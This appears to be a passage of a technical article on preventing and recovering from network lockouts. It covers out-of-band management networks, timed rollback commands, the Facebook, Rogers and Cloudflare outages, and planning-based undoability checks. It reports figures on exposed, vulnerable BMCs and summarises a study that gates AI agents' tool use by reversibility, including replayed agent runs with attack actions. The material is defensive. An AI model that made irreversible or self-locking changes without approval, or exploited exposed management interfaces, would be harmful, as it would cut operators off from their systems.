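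The design might not have prevented the largest lockouts. Rogers' core routers ran out of memory and crashed, which would presumably have taken down any virtual routers inside them. At Facebook, the outcome would have depended on what the unpublished command did. If it only steered traffic away from the backbone, a self-built network on the same fibre might have kept working, but if it switched the ports off, that network would probably have failed too. Eckert and Behringer concede that management traffic on shared equipment "can never fully achieve the same level of separation" as a network of its own.

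The management network may also be slow, because many devices would handle its traffic in software instead of in their fast forwarding chips, and one large software download could overload it. It uses only IPv6, which many companies' management programs didn't support when Eckert and Behringer wrote in 2018. Its addresses don't show where a device is, so they recommend giving devices DNS names. Relying on those names in an emergency would bring back the dependence on DNS that reportedly caused Facebook's backup to fail. Storing a copy of the names in the control centre would avoid this.

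Eckert and Behringer also advise engineers to do routine work over the ordinary network, which is faster, but to connect through the management network from the start when making a change that could break the ordinary one. An engineer who does this knows that the backup works before she makes the change, and her session should stay open if the change goes wrong. The advice applies to any kind of out-of-band access.

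### Why backup networks fail when people need them

After the Facebook outage, many commentators argued that an out-of-band network would have prevented or shortened it. Within days, Dutt and Sinn wrote that this put too much faith in such networks, which can break like any other.

In their experience, companies often build the management network from equipment left over after upgrades to the main one. Fewer people watch it, and repairs to it have lower priority. Many engineers try it only when they are about to make a risky change. If it is broken, they may not be able to fix it easily without disrupting the planned change.

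A management network for a few hundred devices can be very simple, with everything on one large local network and no routing. With many more devices, that design becomes fragile. Engineers can add routing to make it more robust, but the management network then starts to become as complicated as the network it backs up, and as easy to misconfigure. Most devices also have only one management port, so a single fault or maintenance job on the management network can cut a device off from it.

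Console servers avoid some of these problems but have others. Serial cables only work over short distances, so a company may need a separate console server for just a few devices, or equipment to extend the cables. Dutt and Sinn observe that large operators often rely on console servers alone for out-of-band access, while ordinary businesses tend not to have them. Most companies therefore have two ways into a device instead of three.

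If a company monitors its routers through the management network, a fault in that network stops it from seeing routers that may be working perfectly, and staff have to decide whether to treat this as an emergency. The main network is usually more reliable, but monitoring through it doesn't show whether the management network works. Few monitoring systems use both networks.

Dutt and Sinn give no figures for how often management networks fail, so their case rests on experience. They argue that companies should keep the management network and maintain it as carefully as the main one, test every path to every device regularly, and block changes to any device whose backup path is down. Some companies already have a program that connects to each console port on a schedule and reports failures.

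Another invented example shows how much frequent testing helps. Suppose a backup path breaks about once every two years, and nobody notices until the next test, when it is repaired immediately. With a test every 90 days, each break lasts 45 days on average, so the path is unavailable about 6 percent of the time. With a daily test, it is unavailable less than 0.1 percent of the time. If a change affects 100 devices whose backup paths fail independently, the chance that all 100 paths are working is under 1 percent with the 90-day test and about 93 percent with the daily one.

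Without frequent tests, then, a rule that blocks changes when a backup is down would stop almost every large change, and engineers would soon look for ways around it. The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, because when the main network is failing and the backup is already broken, the blocked change may be the one that would fix the main network.

A light that shows the link is up doesn't prove that anyone can log in. A program that checks console ports from inside the company, using the company's DNS and single sign-on, will keep reporting success even if the backup would fail without those services. A better test starts from outside the company, with those services blocked, and ends by running a harmless command on the device. Meta's BellJar tests take a similar approach to recovery procedures.

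### A second way in for attackers

A management path that still works when the rest of the network has failed is also valuable to an intruder. The NSA considers a physically separate management network the safest design, but says the extra cables, servers and network devices make it expensive. Separating the traffic with software on shared cables is cheaper, but a mistake can send management traffic over the ordinary network. For both designs, the NSA advises encrypting all management traffic and never leaving a device's management interface open to the internet.

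Following security advice can also remove a way to reach the devices. The NSA recommends that devices accept management connections only from the management network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Enhanced visibility and hardening guidance*, published jointly with US and other agencies in December 2024, recommends the same and calls for a physically separate network. A company that follows this advice and has no other access has replaced one way into its routers with another. If the management network fails, the routers will keep carrying traffic, but nobody will be able to change them remotely.

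Console servers with an outside line can supply a second path. The NSA recommends serial connections for critical devices for a different reason: an intruder who has taken over a router can't use its serial cable to attack other devices on the management network. The outside line also needs protection, usually a VPN. If staff log in to that VPN through the company's ordinary single sign-on, they lose the second path whenever single sign-on fails.

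BMCs have an especially poor security record. An intruder who controls one can switch the server off or use its console, below the level at which most security software operates. The intruder could also disable protections that check the server's software as it starts, and spread to other machines undetected, according to SecurityWeek's report on 2023 guidance from CISA and the NSA. The agencies advised companies to change default passwords, put BMCs on an isolated network and install updates. The same month, CISA gave US government agencies 14 days to deal with management interfaces exposed to the internet, including those of BMCs, according to iTnews' *CISA bans remote management of network devices*.

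Companies elsewhere have been slow to do the same. In July 2026, Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that researchers had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet with a 13-year-old flaw. In August, the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in equipment from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that about 51,000 devices responded to an internet-wide scan for the usual BMC protocol. Nearly half returned a scrambled password that an attacker could try to crack, without requiring a login. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives a higher figure of 86,000 exposed BMCs, from research by Moore's company, runZero. In September, runZero published details of critical flaws in OpenBMC,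 a free BMC program, including one that let attackers bypass the login (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

Many of these BMCs are on the internet by accident. A server often shares a network port with its BMC. If the BMC's settings reset, the BMC can automatically request an address from whatever network that port is connected to, which may be public. Sharing a port also makes recovery harder, because one unplugged cable or misconfigured switch cuts off both the server and its BMC.

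Out-of-band access is still worth keeping despite these problems, because without it every serious lockout may require hours of travel. But the risk of leaving an unpatched BMC on the public internet outweighs the benefit, since an intruder who finds it can lock out the owner. A BMC on a guarded management network, with a login that works when single sign-on is down, keeps most of the benefit at much lower risk.

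### How many organisations can get in quickly

A survey published in November 2026 suggests that few organisations can reach their equipment immediately when the main network fails. In July and August, Opengear, which sells out-of-band management products, surveyed 514 chief information officers and chief information security officers in India, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia (Mitchell, 2026, *Opengear says resilience delays AI & edge projects*).

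Opengear divided the respondents into a better-prepared group and a "reactive" group, based on how well they could recover equipment remotely, how often they tested this without the main network, and how much they relied on sending engineers to the site. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* that even in the better-prepared group, only 15 percent said they could get secure management access right away if the main network failed. In the same group, 93 percent were confident that they could isolate compromised systems during an attack while keeping access to everything else, though Pogorelec points out that they would have to reach those systems first.

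Routine infrastructure changes led to the Facebook and Rogers outages. In the survey, only 49 percent of the better-prepared group and 28 percent of the reactive group were very confident of keeping access and control during such changes.

Opengear has a commercial interest in these results. Its earlier survey, *Only 9% of Global Organizations Avoid Network Outages in an Average Quarter* (2023), also concluded that companies needed more resilient networks. The answers are all executives' own estimates, and senior managers may not know how long an emergency login takes. "Right away" is also a demanding standard. An organisation that needs ten minutes would miss it, as would one that has to send an engineer across the country.

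The cost comparison is even weaker. Opengear reports that outages cost the better-prepared group an estimated average of $12.4 million over 12 months, compared with $18.8 million for the reactive group. The groups may also differ in size, industry or how well they run their networks, so the gap doesn't show how much money out-of-band access saves.

The answers about testing are easier to believe, since executives have little reason to invent a failing. About one in six organisations in each group said they did no formal testing of network resilience.

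## Timed rollback: changes that undo themselves unless confirmed

Timed rollback places the undo action on the device before the change takes effect. The device returns to its earlier configuration at a deadline unless someone confirms the new one first. Nobody has to deliver the undo action, whereas out-of-band access gives an operator a second way to deliver it.

### The procedure

An administrator changing a server's firewall over SSH would take these steps:

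1. Save the current firewall rules in a file on the server.
2. Start a timer on the server that will reload that file in, say, five minutes.
3. Apply the new rules.
4. Open a new connection to the server and test anything else the change could have affected.
5. If everything works, cancel the timer. If she can't connect, wait.

If the new rules lock her out, she can't cancel the timer, so the server reloads the old rules when it runs out, and the lockout ends without anyone's help. The reload uses only the server's own processor, clock and disk, so it works without a network route, DNS or a login.

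The administrator has to start the timer before making the change, because afterwards she may be unable to. The timer also has to run on the server, because one on her laptop would send the undo command over the connection that the change had just broken.

On Linux, the `at` program can act as the timer by running a command later:

```
iptables-save > /root/rules.old
echo 'iptables-restore < /root/rules.old' | at now + 5 minutes
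```

To keep the new rules, she deletes the job with `atrm` and the job's number. These lines cover only IPv4, so IPv6 needs its own pair of lines. Running the restore command once by hand before changing anything is worthwhile, because a typo in it would otherwise show up only when the rollback failed. Reloading the current rules normally does no harm.

### Built-in versions

The router manufacturer Juniper made the technique popular among network engineers. Dutt and Sinn call its arrival "life changing" and say many devices still lack anything like it. An engineer edits a draft configuration and types `commit confirmed`. According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, the router checks the syntax, activates the draft and returns to the old configuration after ten minutes unless she enters `commit` or `commit check`. Another command shows how long is left before the rollback.

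NETCONF, a standard protocol that management programs use to configure network equipment, has a similar feature. Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the standard, RFC 6241, which requires the device to revert if no confirming message arrives within the timeout (600 seconds by default). Kent (2019), in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, discusses a second rule, that the device must revert at once if the session that made the change ends early. A program that logs out to test whether it can log back in would therefore undo its own change, unless it marks the change as persistent, which lets a later session confirm it.

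The `netplan try` command in Netplan, Ubuntu's network configuration program, applies a change and waits 120 seconds for confirmation. The script *iptables-apply* (Krafft and GW, 2006) saves the old firewall rules, applies the new ones and waits ten seconds for the administrator to type "y".

| Method | Default time limit | What keeps the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juniper `commit confirmed` | 10 minutes | The engineer enters `commit` or `commit check` |
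| NETCONF confirmed commit | 10 minutes | The management program sends a second commit message |
| `netplan try` | 2 minutes | The administrator accepts at a prompt, or a program sends a signal |
| `iptables-apply` | 10 seconds | The administrator types "y" |
| Scheduled job with `at` | None; the administrator chooses | The administrator deletes the job |
| VMware vSphere network rollback | 30 seconds | The host can still reach its management server |

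### Reverting when the manager disappears

The last method in the table needs no human confirmation. VMware's vSphere runs virtual machines on physical servers, called hosts, and manages them through a central program called vCenter. vCenter can apply one set of network settings, called a "distributed switch", to many hosts at once. A mistake in those settings could disconnect every host from vCenter, leaving it unable to send the correction.

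By default, a host that loses contact with vCenter after a network change reverts to its last valid settings. Broadcom's *Understanding network rollback and recovery in vSphere 7.0 and later* lists changes that can trigger this, including new DNS or routing settings, a new address for the host's management connection and the removal of a network card. According to VMware, if rollback is switched off, an administrator has to repair the affected hosts from their direct consoles.

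A timed rollback can undo a correct change that is merely slow, because the host treats any missed deadline as a failure. Broadcom's *Migrating an ESXi management interface from vSphere Standard Virtual Switch* describes a move to a distributed switch that failed even though the host stayed reachable throughout, apart from one or two lost test packets. The host or vCenter was too busy to finish within 30 seconds, so the host reversed the move. Broadcom's fix is to raise the limit, for example to 120 seconds.

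Testing contact with one management server can also miss failures, because a host may still reach vCenter after a change that has cut off its customers. Blevins's NANOG slides on network automation describe a program on each network device that runs broader checks. After loading a new configuration, it looks for a default route, measures how much the number of routes received and announced has changed, and tries to reach selected machines. If a check fails, it rolls back the configuration and reports the failure.

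### Choosing the time limit

The timer has to run long enough for the change's effects to appear and for someone to test them. But if the change causes a lockout, the operator has to wait for the timer to run out.

Suppose an engineer is changing a router's settings. She expects any effect on routes to appear within three minutes and needs two more to open a new connection and run her tests, so she sets the timer to six minutes, which leaves one to spare. If the change cuts her off immediately, the router reverts after six minutes and the network may need another minute to settle, so the outage lasts about seven. With Juniper's ten-minute default, it would last about eleven. A two-minute timer would shorten it to three, but it would also undo a good change before she finished testing, unless she confirmed the change too early.

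A firewall rule takes effect at once, so `iptables-apply` can use a short confirmation timeout, although ten seconds leaves little time to open another window and log in. Network changes take longer. According to Netplan's documentation, some configurations need over a minute to settle, such as those using STP, a protocol that prevents traffic from circling between switches.

DNS faults can take even longer to appear. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, cached DNS answers hid part of the damage for about twenty minutes. Waiting for such answers to expire would require a timer of perhaps 25 minutes and risk an outage of the same length. It would be better to test the DNS servers directly, bypassing the cache, so that a fault shows up immediately and a short timer is enough.

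People also forget to confirm. In NANOG's *junos config commit question*, an engineer describes setting Juniper's rollback timer to five minutes and an egg timer to three, because they would otherwise forget to confirm and the router would undo a good change.

### Confirming too soon, or by accident

The most serious weakness of timed rollback is that confirming a change removes the protection. If an engineer confirms after two minutes and the change breaks her access after five, she is locked out, just as she would be without a timer.

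The administrator may also confirm the change over a connection that is a poor test of access. The engineer with the egg timer checks for a lockout by pressing Enter a few times in the existing session. That would reveal a missing route, since every packet needs one, but it could miss a firewall rule that blocks only new logins. `iptables-apply` displays the relevant prompt, "Can you establish NEW connections to the machine?", but it accepts a "y" typed in the old session and can't check whether the administrator tried.

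Automatic confirmation can be weaker still. Junos Space, Juniper's management platform, uses confirmed commits by default on every device that supports them. Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform* says that the platform sends the confirmation immediately after the commit. This protects the platform's connection from a change that breaks it at once, but leaves no time for slower effects to appear. A script running on the device would be worse, because it could confirm the change while the device was unreachable. An automatic confirmation is useful only if it comes from outside the device, over a new connection, after the effects have had time to appear.

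On Juniper routers, an engineer can also confirm a change by accident. `commit check` ordinarily checks a draft for mistakes, but it confirms any pending change too, so she might run it on her next edit and make the previous one permanent. Several people can edit the same router at once, so a colleague who commits an unrelated change could presumably confirm hers as well.

### Reboots and incomplete reversals

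If a device restarts while the timer is running, the NETCONF standard requires it to come back with the old configuration. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records a proposed exception for persistent changes, which would let the device continue the countdown instead.

Improvised timers may not survive a restart. A command waiting in the background of a login session is lost when the server restarts, whereas `at` normally keeps its jobs on disk. According to Netplan, rebooting after `netplan try` should fix any leftover problems, but only if the files on disk hold the settings the administrator wants. If they still contain the new settings, the server will start with those and no timer will be running to undo them.

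`iptables-apply` has a related weakness. It keeps the old rules in a temporary file, which it deletes when it receives the signal that a login session has ended. If the session closes during the countdown, the script may have nothing left to restore. If a firewall rule silently blocks the connection, the server will rarely detect the loss within ten seconds, so the rollback still goes ahead. Running the script inside `tmux`, which keeps a session alive after its connection closes, avoids the problem.

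Even a rollback that runs on time may not restore everything. Netplan has known bugs that can leave the new settings in place, so its manual tells users to check. Launchpad's *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*, a request to add the command to Ubuntu, lists settings the command can't undo for bridges, which join networks in software, and bonds, which combine several network connections into one. The underlying software may apply these settings only when it creates the bridge or bond. If `iptables-apply` finds an older type of startup script for Fail2ban, it stops Fail2ban before changing the rules. It restarts Fail2ban after a success but not after a rollback, so the server gets its old firewall back without Fail2ban's protection against password guessing.

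A rollback can also restore a device correctly but leave its configuration inconsistent with its neighbours'. Suppose two routers use a shared password to exchange routes, and an engineer changes it on both. She confirms the change on the first router but forgets to confirm it on the second, which reverts to the old password. The routers stop exchanging routes, and if she could reach the second only through the first, the rollback has locked her out of it. In vSphere, a host that rejects an invalid change may no longer match the distributed switch, which somebody then has to correct by hand.

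Facebook built a remedy for this into Robotron, the system it used to configure its network devices. *Robotron*, a 2016 paper, describes an "atomic" mode for changes that several devices must make together. If any device reports an error or takes too long, Robotron rolls back the change on all of them.

Restoring the old settings also may not repair the damage the change caused. At Rogers in 2022, a timer on the distribution router could have restored the deleted filter, but the flood of routes began crashing the core routers within two minutes, and someone might still have had to restart them.

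### Whether it would have shortened large outages

The change that caused Cloudflare's outage on 21 June 2022 was well suited to timed rollback. Engineers were adding labels to some of the routes Cloudflare announced, and accidentally moved those routes below a rule that rejected all remaining routes. When the change reached 19 of Cloudflare's busiest data centres at 06:27 UTC, they went offline. According to *Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022), the change also removed the engineers' direct access to all 19, so they had to use backup procedures to get in.

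The engineers understood the cause by 06:58 but didn't finish reversing the change until 07:42, partly because they undid repairs that colleagues had just made. Strickx and Hartman concluded that automated commit-confirm would have "greatly reduced" the time needed to end the outage. The configuration they published is in Juniper's format. If each router had used Juniper's default timer and nothing had confirmed the change, the routers would have reverted at around 06:37, without anyone needing to coordinate the repair.

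The Facebook outage is a harder case. If the backbone routers had returned to their earlier state after ten minutes, the data centres would have reconnected, and the DNS servers would have passed their health test and announced their routes again. Facebook would still have had to handle the returning traffic, but probably with warmer caches than it had after six hours.

Dutt and Sinn doubt that a timer would have worked. In their reading, the damage was slightly delayed because updates take time to spread across a backbone, so an operator or program could have confirmed the change before anything went wrong. They conclude that artificial timeouts provide only "the illusion" of a solution. This is a good argument against confirming quickly but a less persuasive one against timers in general, because a delay of a few minutes fits within Juniper's default limit if the operator waits before confirming.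 Facebook has not published when the command ran, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to start the timer. Facebook's command was meant to assess capacity, so the engineer who ran it had little reason to think it was risky. Dutt and Sinn suggest that Facebook may have skipped a trial run for the same reason.

Facebook's Robotron could already apply a configuration temporarily and undo it unless an engineer confirmed it within a grace period, but only "for certain cases". One practical reason for the limit may have been the number of changes, since backbone devices received an average of more than 12 a week. The paper also doesn't specify whether the countdown ran on each router or on Robotron's own servers. If it ran on the servers, Robotron would have needed a working network to send the rollback, so losing the backbone could have prevented it.

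A rollback timer on the routers would probably have shortened the Facebook outage from hours to minutes, but only if the company had applied it by default to every command that could alter the backbone, including those meant only to take measurements.

### Timers on spacecraft

Automatic recovery is especially valuable on spacecraft. Voyager 2's regular reorientation works like a timed rollback that needs no confirmation, because it happens whether or not anything has gone wrong.

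Commands sent on 21 July 2023 turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, 86 days before the probe's next scheduled orientation reset. On 1 August, ground antennas picked up a faint signal that carried no readable data but showed that the probe was still working. JPL regained full contact on 4 August, before the reset.

At that distance, a timer that needed confirmation would have to run for more than 37 hours. News of a successful change would take 18.5 hours to reach Earth, controllers would need time to check the result, and their confirmation would take another 18.5 hours to return.

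Viking 1, the Mars lander that NASA lost in November 1982, also had a timer, but its designers intended it for a different failure. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, one of the lander's two receivers had already failed. The other was permanently connected to a movable antenna, which the lander aimed at Earth using data in its memory. The lander also transmitted through this antenna, so contact in both directions depended on the aiming data.

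In November 1981, an engineer named Britting proposed a safeguard in case the second receiver failed too. If the lander heard nothing from Earth for eight scheduled contacts in a row, or 56 to 64 days, it would start transmitting without a command. Controllers sent the program to Mars the following January.

Ten months later, new instructions for charging the batteries overwrote the aiming data, so the timer could still switch on the transmitter but couldn't aim the antenna. NASA dates the loss to 11 November, but Mudgway's detailed log shows controllers sending the instructions on 19 November.

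Engineers simulated where the antenna would point if the lander used the battery settings as directions, and found that it would face Earth only by chance, on particular days. Three of their early transmissions were useless because the team had left out a required 256-bit sequence. In February 1983 they listened twice when an automatic transmission was due and heard nothing. They stopped trying to recover the lander in March, though JPL still planned to listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May.

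To have a chance of saving Viking 1, a rollback would have needed a second copy of the aiming data, stored in memory that the battery instructions couldn't overwrite, and a program to reload it after a long period without contact. It might still have failed, because engineers suspected that low battery voltage had also switched off the lander's computer.

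## How to detect a self-locking action before it runs

A timed rollback helps only if an operator thinks to start one. A program that checked every change before it ran would not depend on an operator suspecting a problem, but it would need an exact definition of a reversible action. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, already has such a definition.

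### Adding access to the definition

Planning programs describe a system as a list of facts, such as "the firewall's policy is ACCEPT". A state, *s*, is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action, *a*, has preconditions, which must be true before it can run. It then deletes some facts and adds others, which produces a new state:

*a*[*s*] = (*s* without the deleted facts) ∪ (the added facts)

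Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if other actions can return the system to its original state. Each of those actions must be able to run when its turn comes.

In a lockout, the steps can't run. A planning model will miss this unless access is one of its facts. Take the administrator who sets her firewall's policy to DROP over SSH, with no rule that lets SSH through. If the model contains only the policy, the action looks reversible, because setting the policy back to ACCEPT restores the original state. A better model includes her access:

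| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set DROP over SSH | Policy is ACCEPT; SSH works | Policy is ACCEPT; SSH works | None |
| Set ACCEPT over SSH | SSH works | None | Policy is ACCEPT |
| Set ACCEPT from the console | Console works | None | Policy is ACCEPT; SSH works |

The server starts with an ACCEPT policy and working SSH, and the first action removes both. The administrator then can't restore the policy over SSH. If the provider's console works, the administrator can use it to restore both the policy and SSH access.

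If the model covers several people, it should represent each person's access separately, since a working console is no use to a colleague without the password. An action is self-locking if it could be undone were access not a constraint, but the people responsible for the system can't undo it remotely with the access they have left. They may share the work, for example if a colleague restores SSH from the console and the administrator does the rest.

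AWS's check on new encryption-key policies is a narrow version of this test, covering one principal and one kind of access.

### An undo that might work and one that will

Commands don't always have the intended effect. A server told to restart may hang, for example. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies how this uncertainty affects undoing an action.

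An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its outcome, some plan might undo it. It is strongly reversible if some plan will undo it however each step turns out. Some of these plans rely on retrying. An engineer with a poor cellular link can keep redialling until it connects, and she will get in eventually if each attempt has a fair chance. But nobody can say how many attempts she will need, so Canonaco and colleagues separate retrying plans from those with a fixed maximum cost.

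They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found an undo that might work for 900 of them. They could guarantee one within a fixed amount of effort for only 383. Another 506 had a guaranteed undo that might need any number of retries, at least among the plans the method considered, and 813 actions remained unclassified. The problems concern things like elevators and building blocks, so the proportions don't carry over to network commands. A change log that marks a network command "reversible" should still state which of these kinds of undo the command has.

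An action is uniformly reversible if the same undo works whatever state the system was in before. Changing a server's address is not uniformly reversible, because the undo depends on the old address. This matters in a lockout because people who can't get in often can't inspect the system either, as Rogers' engineers found when they couldn't read their routers' error logs. Saving the old configuration on the device beforehand helps, because the undo is then always the same command, which reloads the saved file.

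### Undoability checks for cloud commands

*Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) applies planning to rented servers on AWS, where a few wrong commands can delete a company's disks. An administrator saves a checkpoint recording the state of the servers, disks and other resources. If something goes wrong, a planning program searches for a sequence of AWS commands that returns them to that state.

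Reversing the commands one at a time may not work. Some have no opposite, and starting a stopped server may not restore its original address.

A year later, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, added a check that administrators could run before making any changes. For each command, the checker does the following:

1. List the states in which the command could run.
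2. Work out every state that could result.
3. Ask the planning program for a way back from each result to the state before it.
4. If any search fails, report that the command is not undoable.

The administrator first chooses which properties must be restorable. For example, no command can restore a disk's original creation time, but that rarely matters. To make deletion reversible, the system only marks a resource as deleted and waits for the administrator to confirm.

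The model covered 35 AWS commands, and the checker solved 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds. Weber and colleagues also used the checker on their own routine tasks, such as enlarging a disk or upgrading an application, and confirmed that they could undo these tasks, given the properties they had chosen. A ten-step undo took about 145 seconds to run, so the operator's access would have to last at least that long.

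In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in this checker. To save time, it skipped many possible states, so it could approve a command that could not always be undone. It also tested some impossible states, such as a stopped server that still had an IP address, and rejected harmless commands because of them. Administrators could prevent these false alarms only by ruling out the impossible states by hand.

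Daum, Weber and colleagues replaced the separate searches with contingent planning, which produces plans that branch depending on observations made along the way. Their planner considers all the possible results of an action together and looks for one branching plan that can restore the original state from any of them. In one test problem, the action switches off an instrument on a satellite. To undo this, the satellite has to switch the instrument back on and recalibrate it, which means turning to face a calibration target. The necessary turns depend on where the satellite is pointing, so the plan has the satellite check that first.

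On the AWS model, the new method classified every command correctly in about 16 seconds, without anyone ruling out states by hand. The old checker took only 3 seconds and was also correct on this model once someone added the missing conditions. The only command that could not be undone was the one that creates an autoscaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand.

Results on 35 families of standard planning problems were more mixed. In 17 of them, the planner proved that many actions could not be undone in some states, but some of those states could never occur. In one family, the planner rejected many actions even though all of them could be undone in practice.

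Daum and colleagues also tested for a looser property, whether a plan can always reach a state at least as good as the original. Creating an autoscaling group passes this test. Their model assumes that having more facts true never makes a state worse. This is a poor assumption for security, since an undo that restored SSH but left an extra port open to the internet could pass.

Neither checker models the operator's access. The 2013 version covers resources such as servers, disks, addresses and security groups (AWS's firewalls), but not logins, permissions or DNS. It also omits failures in which a resource stops responding to commands. Two of its designers, Wada and Weber, explain why in their 2016 patent, *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*. They write that a cloud resource can get stuck this way while starting up, and that a person must then repair it. They suggest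 leaving such failures out because otherwise hardly any command would have a guaranteed undo. That makes sense for their purpose, but a machine that no longer accepts commands is one of the main causes of lockouts.

The 2016 planner can also observe any fact at any time, which a locked-out operator can't do. Every step of its undo plans goes through the same AWS interface, so one revoked credential could stop them all. In principle, a simple remedy is to add a precondition to every command and observation in the model, requiring that a named principal can still perform it.

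### Reversibility Classes

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed a way to classify the tools that AI agents use according to how well someone can undo their effects:

| Class | Effect of the action | Suggested rule for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell a person |
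| R2 | The agent can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the principal can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The second condition, on access, is stricter than the test for a self-locking action. If an agent's firewall rule shuts out the agent but leaves an engineer with a working console, the agent can't restore the old state alone, but the company isn't locked out.

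Waghmare and Sufi place changes to access and credentials in class R3, so an agent has to ask before making each one. This should catch most self-locking actions, but it doesn't distinguish them from harmless changes. If forty-nine firewall changes are harmless and one would lock everybody out, the person approving them would see the same class on all fifty and might well approve them all.

The study covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 tests, but those answers came from its own rules, so the tests show that it follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 of them and put 67 in a higher class, partly because he made different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery.

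Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents. Their system would have paused all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It would have asked for approval nine more times across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from how the system treats web pages, so this result has little bearing on lockouts.

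In recovery experiments, restoring the saved copy of a file erased a colleague's work in all eight trials where the colleague had edited the file after the agent did. Operators can make the same mistake in an outage, as Cloudflare's engineers did in June 2022 when they undid one another's repairs. An undo should first check whether anyone has changed the system since the original action.

None of the experiments involved revoking access or changing permissions. The study gives a good reason to ask who can undo an action, but it provides no evidence about how many lockouts the classes would prevent.

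### A check based on access paths

An operator or a program can look for a self-locking action without a full planning model. The check needs a list of access paths and what each one depends on:

1. Write down the undo commands and the devices that have to receive them.
2. List every remote path to those devices and the people or programs that can use it.
3. For each path, list everything it needs, including what those things need in turn.
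4. Simulate the change and list everything it breaks. If the effect on a component is uncertain, assume that the component fails.
5. Cross out every path that needs something on the list of broken components.
6. Allow the change only if a remaining path has passed a recent test, can carry the whole undo, and is open to someone responsible for the system.

A path survives only if the change breaks nothing the path needs. If a path can use either of two components, such as a main and a spare login server, it should appear on the list twice, once with each.

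The simulation should ignore open sessions and stored DNS answers, since neither is sure to last until the end of the repair.

Suppose a company has a data centre containing a router, a jump host and a login server. Engineers at home have two ways in:

```
Ordinary:   laptop → VPN → router → jump host → every device
Emergency:  laptop → cellular link → console server → serial port of every device
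```

The VPN, the jump host and the console server all check passwords with the login service. Each device also has its own password for serial logins, which the engineers keep on paper. Both paths passed a test yesterday.

One engineer wants to block an attacker by adding a firewall rule to the router, but the rule's address range includes the VPN's addresses. Another wants to stop the login service for an upgrade and restart it afterwards.

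| | Add the firewall rule | Stop the login service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the change breaks | The VPN's route to the jump host | The login service |
| Ordinary path | Broken | Broken, because the VPN and jump host need the login service |
| Emergency path | Works | Broken, because the console server needs the login service |
| Undo | Delete the rule through the router's serial port | Start the service through the login server's serial port |
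| Result | Allow | Block |

The firewall rule is a mistake, but engineers can recover from it. Stopping the login service is a routine step that an engineer could normally undo by sending one command over the serial cable, but once the service stops, nobody can log in to the console server to use the cable. The engineer's current session might last long enough for her to restart the service, unless her laptop loses its connection first.

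The company can fix this by giving the console server its own emergency account, so that the emergency path no longer depends on the login service. Once the company has tested the account, the upgrade passes the check.

A working access path may still be too slow for reversing the action. Serial connections often run at 9,600 bits per second, which is fast enough for typing commands. But sending a one-gigabyte copy of a router's old software at that speed would take more than nine days, so the copy has to be on the router before the upgrade starts.

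### Computing which routes survive

In a large network, nobody can work out by hand what a routing change will break, but Batfish, a free program for analysing network configurations, can simulate the change. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish in 2015, describes using it to find errors before engineers install a configuration. Batfish found many errors in the networks of two universities, and the operators confirmed most of them.

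Batfish reads the proposed configuration of every device and simulates the routing protocols to predict where each device would send traffic. It then searches for packets that would not reach their intended destination. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes.

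An analysis program checks whether one machine can reach another by starting at the first and following each device's choice of next hop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the usual definition of reachability, which is that the path must end at the destination without a drop or a loop. A lockout check traces paths from the addresses operators connect from to the management ports of the devices they might have to repair. It must also trace the replies, because a device that receives commands but can't answer is no easier to control than one that can't be reached.

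*Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes three of Batfish's standard queries. `reachability` checks whether given packets can reach given locations, `traceroute` follows a packet along its path, and `differentialReachability` compares two versions of a network. An operator could run `differentialReachability` on the current and proposed configurations to look for management connections that would be lost. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) also uses Batfish to check whether repairs proposed by AI models give a network the intended behaviour.

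In the data centre example, the comparison would show that the firewall rule cuts the VPN off from the jump host. It would show no difference if the login service stopped, because every packet would still arrive. Reachability analysis covers only the network route, so the operator has to check the other five links of the access path separately.

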